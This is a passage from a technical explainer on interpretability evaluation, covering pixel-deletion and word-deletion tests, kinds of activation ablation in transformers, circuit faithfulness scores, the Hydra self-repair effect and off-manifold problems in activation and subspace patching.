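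Weighting altered pictures by realism requires a reliable realism score and some altered pictures that look realistic. If every masked picture looks unrealistic, the weights only rank how unrealistic each one is. If the realism score multiplies the model's output, the attributions can start to describe what makes a picture typical, as happened with Yeh and colleagues' density-weighted values.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. Their example has 64 features, each with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other and a variance of 0.3. A classifier using any single feature gets about 97% of cases right, so deleting features in any order barely changes accuracy until nearly all are gone. In their experiment, ROAR and ROAD gave the same scores to the correct explanation and to pure noise.

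GOAR shifts the whole picture instead. It subtracts the attribution map from the picture and adds a little noise. It then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, to bring the result back towards the data manifold. Finally, it retrains the classifier and counts how many pictures the classifier has misclassified at any point as the shift grows. Without the diffusion step, the retrained network learned to recognise traces of the subtracted map, and every method scored worse than random.

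Park and colleagues checked GOAR on three tabular datasets where the model was simple enough that they could see which features it used. GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.66 with the overlap between each explanation method's top features and the true ones. For ROAR, the correlations were −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87, so more accurate explanations tended to get worse scores. EVAL-X also had negative correlations.

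These numbers are weaker evidence for GOAR than they seem. The benchmark treats the coefficients of a simple model, such as a logistic regression, as the true explanation. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so gradient explanations are correct by definition. Subtracting the gradient also directly pushes a case towards the other class. A SHAP value is in units of the output, so subtracting it from a feature measured in years or dollars has no obvious meaning. Park and colleagues themselves say that deleting pixels is acceptable if the aim is to rank individual pixels.

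### Deletion tests for text

Deleting one word often leaves an ordinary phrase, but deleting nine out of ten leaves fragments that nobody would write.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained the text model itself on inputs with randomly hidden words, so that the model being tested is the one that needs explaining. Models trained this way often scored worse than ordinary ones on comprehensiveness and on sufficiency, which measures how well the marked words alone preserve the prediction.

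Hase and colleagues argue against preferring the ordinary models for that reason. An ordinary model's response to fragments depends on its built-in tendencies and on the random seed of its training run, so its explanations depend on them too. Training on inputs with hidden words reduces this influence. These inputs don't exactly match the ones explanations produce, because training hides words at random and explanations don't. An exact match would require training on the masks that the explanation method produces. Hase and colleagues tried this only to a limited extent, for instance in the last pass through the training data.

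Retraining the largest language models from scratch for each explanation method and deletion level is far too expensive. Hiding random words during training takes much less compute, but developers must choose to do it before training. It is unclear how much the bias towards clumped masks matters for text. Song and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had shown it mainly for images, where neighbouring pixels are very similar, and that it could take a different form in text.

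## Do ablations inside a neural network have the same problem?

To find out what one part of a neural network does, researchers often ablate it, meaning they overwrite its output, run the rest of the network and record how the answer changes. This has the same problem as deleting a pixel from an input image. The later layers were trained only on internal values that real inputs produce, and an ablation can give them values, or combinations of values, that no real input produces.

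Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's. MLP blocks, which are small networks of neurons, process each token's list separately. Both kinds of component read the residual stream and add their output to it, layer after layer:

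$$z^{l}=z^{l-1}+a^{l}+m^{l}$$

Here $z^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ is the sum of that layer's attention head outputs, and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP block. The model converts the last $z$ into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The values that components produce along the way are called activations.

### Five ways to replace an activation

Let $h(x)$ be a component's activation on the input $x$, and let $f(x;a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when someone overwrites that activation with $a$. The main kinds of ablation differ only in the choice of $a$:

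| Ablation | Replacement $a$ | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything the component writes |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[h(X')]$, the average over many inputs | Whatever varies between inputs |
| Noise | $h(x)+\epsilon$ | Part of the information, depending on the size of the noise |
| Resample | $h(X')$ for another random input $X'$ | This input's information, with another input's in its place |
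| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does least harm | Whatever varies between inputs |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last of these. With $\mathcal L$ as a measure of how far two outputs differ, the best constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal L\big(f(X;a),f(X)\big)\big]$$

No formula gives $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.

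Adding noise differs from the other ablations because the original value is still in the sum, so later layers can recover some of it. In a common version, researchers add noise to the token embeddings, run the model, and copy the component's activation from that run.

### A constant head and a two-valued component

Suppose a head's output $h$ is 100 for every input, and a later step subtracts 100. If everything else contributes $w$, the final output is $h+w-100$. Zero ablation lowers the final output by 100 for every input, so the head looks vital. The head looks useless under mean ablation, which replaces 100 with 100. Both results are correct, because the rest of the network depends on the 100, but the head carries no information about the input and a constant could replace it.

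Now suppose a component writes $+1$ for half of all inputs and $-1$ for the other half. Its mean is 0, which never occurs. The damage from that 0 depends on how the later layers use the component. If they use only its size, so that the output is $|h|$, the output is 1 for every input and the component is uninformative. Mean ablation nevertheless changes the output to 0, while resampling always gives the right answer. If the output is $h$ itself, resampling gives the right sign half the time and an error of 2 the other half. The average squared change in the output is:

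| Ablation | Always 100 | $\pm1$, only the size matters | $\pm1$, the sign matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column repeats an earlier result for permutation importance, where a random plausible value caused twice as much squared error as the best guess. The optimal constant in the last column is 0, so even the least harmful constant can be a value the component never produces.

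Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the activations of neurons inside attention heads in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. Most neurons' activations clustered symmetrically around zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation would replace them with nearly the same value. A minority did not, and one neuron's activations had two peaks, neither at zero. Pochinkov et al. suggest replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its average.

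### Real values in combinations that never occur

Resampling avoids the impossible 0 because it always uses a value that the component produced on some input. But it combines that value with activations from a different input, which is how spliced inputs arise. Suppose two heads, A and B, each write $+1$ or $-1$ and always agree. If a researcher resamples A alone, the two disagree half the time. A later neuron that computes $\max(0,\,A-B-1)$ outputs 0 on every real input, but it fires when the resampled A is $+1$ and B is $-1$, in a quarter of the runs.

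Li and Janson divide the harm that an ablation does into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input like some other input, or in a way it never treated any input in training. They argue that an importance score should measure deletion alone, and that the optimal constant comes closest to doing so. They prove that no other uninformative replacement does less harm. If a replacement is random and independent of the input, its expected loss is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant.

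They compared the methods on the language model GPT-2 small, using sentences in which it must complete a gift-giving scene with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute all the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, which is correct by their definition, but extra damage doesn't necessarily mean that the network was in a strange state. In the table above, resampling does twice the damage of the best constant only because it often supplies the wrong sign.

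The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful kind of resampling, in which the replacement comes from the same sentence with different random names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and ordinary resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

The careful version of ablation resembles conditional filling, since the replacement comes from an input that matches the original in most respects. It has similar drawbacks. Someone has to write suitable sentence pairs for every task, which may be impossible for general abilities. The replacement can also leak information, because it depends on the original sentence.

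Pochinkov and colleagues found that resampling usually harmed performance most. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models, in steps of 10% until none were left. Mistral 7B, a language model, predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time when intact. With half of the neurons ablated, its accuracy was 51% when they set each neuron to its most common value, 50% with the mean, 48% with zero, and between 18% and 27% with resampling. But with 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, resampling from random tokens gave a lower loss than any of the constants, although not the highest accuracy.

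These results provide little evidence about resampling from realistic data. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, text generated by another model and, for an image model, random pixels. A string of random characters probably produces activations that are as unusual as the string itself.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete explanation of a behaviour by resampling activations. The researcher states which activations should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, swaps them between inputs, and checks whether the model still performs as well. A drop in performance counts against the explanation. But the swaps can create combinations of activations that never otherwise occur, so a drop may only show that the explanation doesn't cover the network's behaviour on those combinations.

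### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to perform some task. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. They call the result the circuit's faithfulness.

The best-studied circuit, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is for the name task in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should answer "Mary". If $\tilde f$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, the faithfulness score is

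$$\frac{\tilde f(x)_{\text{right}}-\tilde f(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{f(x)_{\text{right}}-f(x)_{\text{wrong}}}\times 100$$

where the subscripts refer to the logits of the right and wrong names. At 100% the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. Below zero it prefers the wrong one. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over similar sentences with three different names, and reported 87%.

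Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several ways. Resampling from the three-name sentences gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions, and the median score was well over 100% when the test matched that description most closely. Other versions of the test gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues also surveyed seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had used the same procedure.

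The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the differences first gives $3.3/4.1$, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%. The second calculation also produced much higher scores for the real circuit. Its scores on some single prompts were in the tens of thousands of percent, as expected when the full model hardly prefers either name. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many individual sentences.

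To find out whether one test was clearly right, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so they knew how each model worked. One of these models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries only each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves the value unchanged and the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the position information, and the model fails.

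Earlier researchers had treated the circuit defined by zero ablation as the true one and graded three automatic search methods that rely on resampling against it. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adjusted two of the methods to work on connections and graded all three against the circuit defined by resampling, and each recovered it perfectly. The true circuit for a set of prompts is therefore undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

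More recent benchmarks avoid the ambiguity by fixing the procedure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits, and its tests replace activations with those from a paired prompt that has a different answer. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component or connection by gradient descent, using the same kind of replacement. Its method leads the benchmark's official ranking with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

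That number is suspiciously high. The benchmark averages faithfulness, as a fraction instead of a percentage, over circuits of increasing size, so a circuit that copied the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the logit difference in favor of the right answer is far larger in the ablated models than in the intact model. Arora and colleagues point out that the logit difference has no upper limit and add a second measure based on accuracy. Their scores still describe one kind of ablation, and the Tracr example shows that another kind could require different connections.

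### The case for zero

Wang and colleagues called zero an arbitrary point, and Miller and colleagues note that zero ablation can push a model far outside its usual range. But unlike the other ablations, zero ablation is equivalent to removing the component from the network, because components add their outputs to the residual stream.

That makes zero ablation the right test for anyone who plans to remove the component, for example to make the model smaller and faster. The shortened model will run in the ablated state, so the off-manifold objection no longer applies. In the constant-head example, mean ablation would not reveal that deleting the head breaks the model. An engineer could fix the model by adding a constant 100 to the residual stream, but would first have to find out that the 100 mattered.

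Miller and colleagues defend zero ablation on similar grounds. Zero ablation is appropriate if a researcher wants the circuit for the name task to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over sentences with other names leaves that mechanism in place, because those sentences also call for a name, and so it isolates the part that picks the right name.

Running both tests helps to separate these cases. If zero ablation does great damage and mean ablation almost none, the later layers probably depend on a constant. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for a result that could easily have been an artefact of zeroing. They extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and asked whether removing a task's own circuit hurt that task more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. The extra damage, in percentage points of accuracy,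 depended on the size of the parts and on the method that selected them:

| Parts of the circuit | First selection method (EAP-IG) | Second selection method (RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were thus hardly specific to their task. Zeroing an MLP block also removes whatever it writes for every input, which could damage any task, but Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and report that the conclusions still hold. The choice of ablation changes some findings but not others, so finding out which ones depend on it requires repeating the experiment with a different ablation.

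Their selection methods disagreed more. The component circuits the two methods selected for the same task shared, on average, only 23% of their combined parts.

### Networks that repair the damage

A component can also get a low score because the rest of the network makes up for its absence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, they measured in two ways each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top answer.

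The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit. It is easy to calculate because the logits are a sum of the layers' contributions once a scaling factor is held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and every later layer responds. McGrath and colleagues measured it by resampling, replacing the output with activations from 15 other prompts.

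For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation should also disturb later layers that use the missing output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that normally contributes 10 would get an ablation score of about 3.

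In the extreme case the score is zero. Let $u$ be the input, let a component compute $x=u$, and let the output be

$$y=x+g(x,u),\qquad g(x,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In normal operation $g$ is idle and $x$ supplies the whole output. Setting $x$ to 0 makes $g$ supply $u$ instead, so the output doesn't change. We would conclude from an ablation study that the component does nothing.

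This resembles the compensation effect in feature importance, but here the trained network compensates within a single forward pass. Ablating the component and its backup together would reveal the role of both, but researchers must first find the backup.

It is unclear why networks do this. Wang and colleagues had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues find the effect surprising because it protects against damage that never occurs when the model is in use. They speculate that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can compensate.

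Any single ablation score therefore mixes what the component contributes, how much of that contribution the later layers restore, and how those layers react to an unusual state. Comparing the direct effect with the total effect separates out some of the restoration, but it doesn't show whether the later layers would behave the same way on any real input.

### Why patching leaves the natural region

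A patch replaces all or part of a component's output with values from a real one. Replacing the whole output at least gives a realistic value at that spot. Many experiments replace only part of it, such as one neuron or one direction, and then even the value at that spot can be unrealistic.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple picture. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Take two points in the disc, $(0.9,0.1)$ and $(0.1,0.9)$. Each is about 0.91 from the centre. Now keep the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. The result is $(0.9,0.9)$, whose distance from the centre is

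$$\sqrt{0.9^2+0.9^2}\approx1.27$$

The patched point lies outside the disc, although both of its coordinates are ordinary. The worst case combines $(1,0)$ with $(0,1)$ to give $(1,1)$, which is $\sqrt2$ from the origin.

In this example, if the activations fill the disc evenly and the two points are independent, about one patch in ten falls outside. The share is much larger for a long, thin, slanted region, like the one that strongly correlated neurons form. Grant and colleagues also prove that patching single coordinates, if one tries enough pairs, must leave any region except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, the range of each neuron doesn't depend on the others, so any combination is allowed.

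Grant and colleagues also tested three popular techniques on real networks. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. Another rebuilds activations from a set of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that seems to store particular information, and swaps only the part along that direction. All three produced activations whose distribution differed from the natural one by more than natural samples differed from each other. They add that this doesn't make the techniques invalid, because some departures are harmless.

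### Harmless and pernicious departures

A departure from the manifold is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons, moving from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(5.5,-4.5)$ changes nothing, however unnatural the second point is. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a value, a patch that preserves the sign doesn't change the output, even if it combines the value with activations that never normally occur with it.

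Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs, or if it changes the network's behaviour in some situation that the experiment didn't cover. Their example is small enough to check by hand. A layer has four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three neurons:

$$n_1=\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)$$
$$n_2=\max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\qquad n_3=\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

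The network outputs "class A" if the three add up to more than zero. Natural activations for A are $(1,0,1,0)$, which gives a sum of 0.25 through $n_1$, and $(0,1,1,0)$, which gives 0.5 through $n_2$. Natural activations for B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, and both give zero. The neuron $n_3$ fires on none of the four.

To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. The first B activation becomes $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. Now $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both zero, but $n_3$ equals 0.5, so the network outputs A. This output comes entirely from $n_3$, which plays no part in recognising A naturally, so the experiment is misleading when it seems to confirm that the difference vector carries the model's concept of A.

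If we first move the patched point to the nearest mixture of real A activations, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, all three neurons are inactive and the network outputs B. That point is also the average of the two A activations, so the network doesn't classify the average of two real A activations as A, which is another form of the problem with mean ablation.

The same patch can have effects that appear only under other conditions. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, to the network, along with a number from another part of the network that favours C. When that number is low, the patched network still answers A. It answers C once the number exceeds 0.75, whereas on natural activations the number would have to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values would not notice this difference.

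A departure from the model's usual activations undermines a claim about how the model normally works. It may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model's output, since a hidden pathway may do that as well as any other.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for patched activations that are far from the average of natural activations with the same intended meaning. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, it also made the discovered directions work better on classes left out of the search. They caution that hidden pathways may still be active even when the activations are closer to natural ones.

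### The dispute over subspace patching

DAS and similar methods swap only part of an activation, which is called subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can create an illusion. For example, suppose there are two numbers, $d$ and $m$. The first, $d$, is $+1$ if the subject of a sentence is plural and $-1$ if it is singular, but later layers ignore it. The second, $m$, is 0 on every real input, but later layers would respond to it if it changed.

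Swapping $d$ alone does nothing, because later layers ignore it. Swapping $m$ alone does nothing, because it is always 0. Now swap the part along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, from a plural source $h_s=(1,0)$ into a singular target $h_t=(-1,0)$:

$$\hat h=h_t+\big[(h_s-h_t)\cdot v\big]\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Now $m = 1$, and the output changes. The patch has turned a difference that has no effect on the output into a signal that the model never uses. If the output shifts towards the plural verb, it looks as though the researcher has found where the model stores grammatical number. Swapping both coordinates would have shown that this is wrong, since $(1,0)$ leaves the output unchanged.

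Wu and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice. It is hard to settle the question in a real network, where nobody knows in advance which successful patches work through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to two models with about 7 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

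$$\max\big(0,\ u\cdot x-b\big)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP block, $u$ is a fixed direction and the threshold $b$ is just above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any test prompt. The unit is silent on every test prompt, so the model's answers stay the same, but a patch can set it off. Switching the planted units off then shows exactly which patches depended on them.

The tasks were to choose the right verb form ("The keys near the cabinet" needs "are") and the right pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" needs "he"). Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million patches of various kinds. They then tested whether a detector could tell which of the patches that gave the intended answer did so through a planted pathway.

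The obvious detector measures how far the patched activation lies from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen developed another, which reruns the model with every later neuron confined to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and records how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations. In the results below, which are for the pronoun task, a score of 1 means that the detector ranks every wrong-mechanism success above every genuine one, and 0.5 is chance.

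| Model | Planted pathway | Distance from natural activations | Confining later neurons | Confining after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | New silent units | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Unusual combinations of ordinary values | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | New silent units | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unusual combinations of ordinary values | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

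Distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the genuine successes, because the patches that succeeded for the wrong reason were closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. If so, checking that a patch stays near real activations can lead researchers to accept the wrong patches.

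Confining the later neurons to their natural range worked well when the hidden pathway made single neurons behave abnormally. That success is partly built into the test, because confining a silent unit this way switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. A harder test is a pathway that spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual. The variant with projection detected many of these pathways in some models and tasks, but no detector was reliably better than chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

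The search methods also tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathway involved abnormal single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful patches from DAS worked mainly through it, depending on the model and type of pathway. For verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has a strong natural signal, the share was at most about 7%. Gradient descent tends to find the direction that changes the answer most easily, and that direction sometimes works through a hidden pathway.

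A penalty on unnatural activations in the later layers largely fixed this in GPT-2 small, cutting the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty helped less when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. On the pronoun task, with pathways that involved abnormal single neurons, it made successful patches rarer, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still worked through the planted pathway.

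These results support Makelov and his co-authors' claim that the problem can occur, but the evidence from unmodified models is closer to Wu and colleagues' position. In those models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods relied on later neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had found earlier and the single most prominent direction. It still succeeded on about a quarter to a third of the examples, and none of those 2,232 successes showed any sign of a hidden pathway. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal is spread over many directions.

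Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the verb task depended on neurons being outside their natural range. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates, because later layers may partly compensate for confining the neurons, which would distort the measurement.

They also ran the check on the models with planted pathways, to see what it would miss. It caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved abnormal single neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations of ordinary values. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore almost no evidence about pathways that involve only such combinations.
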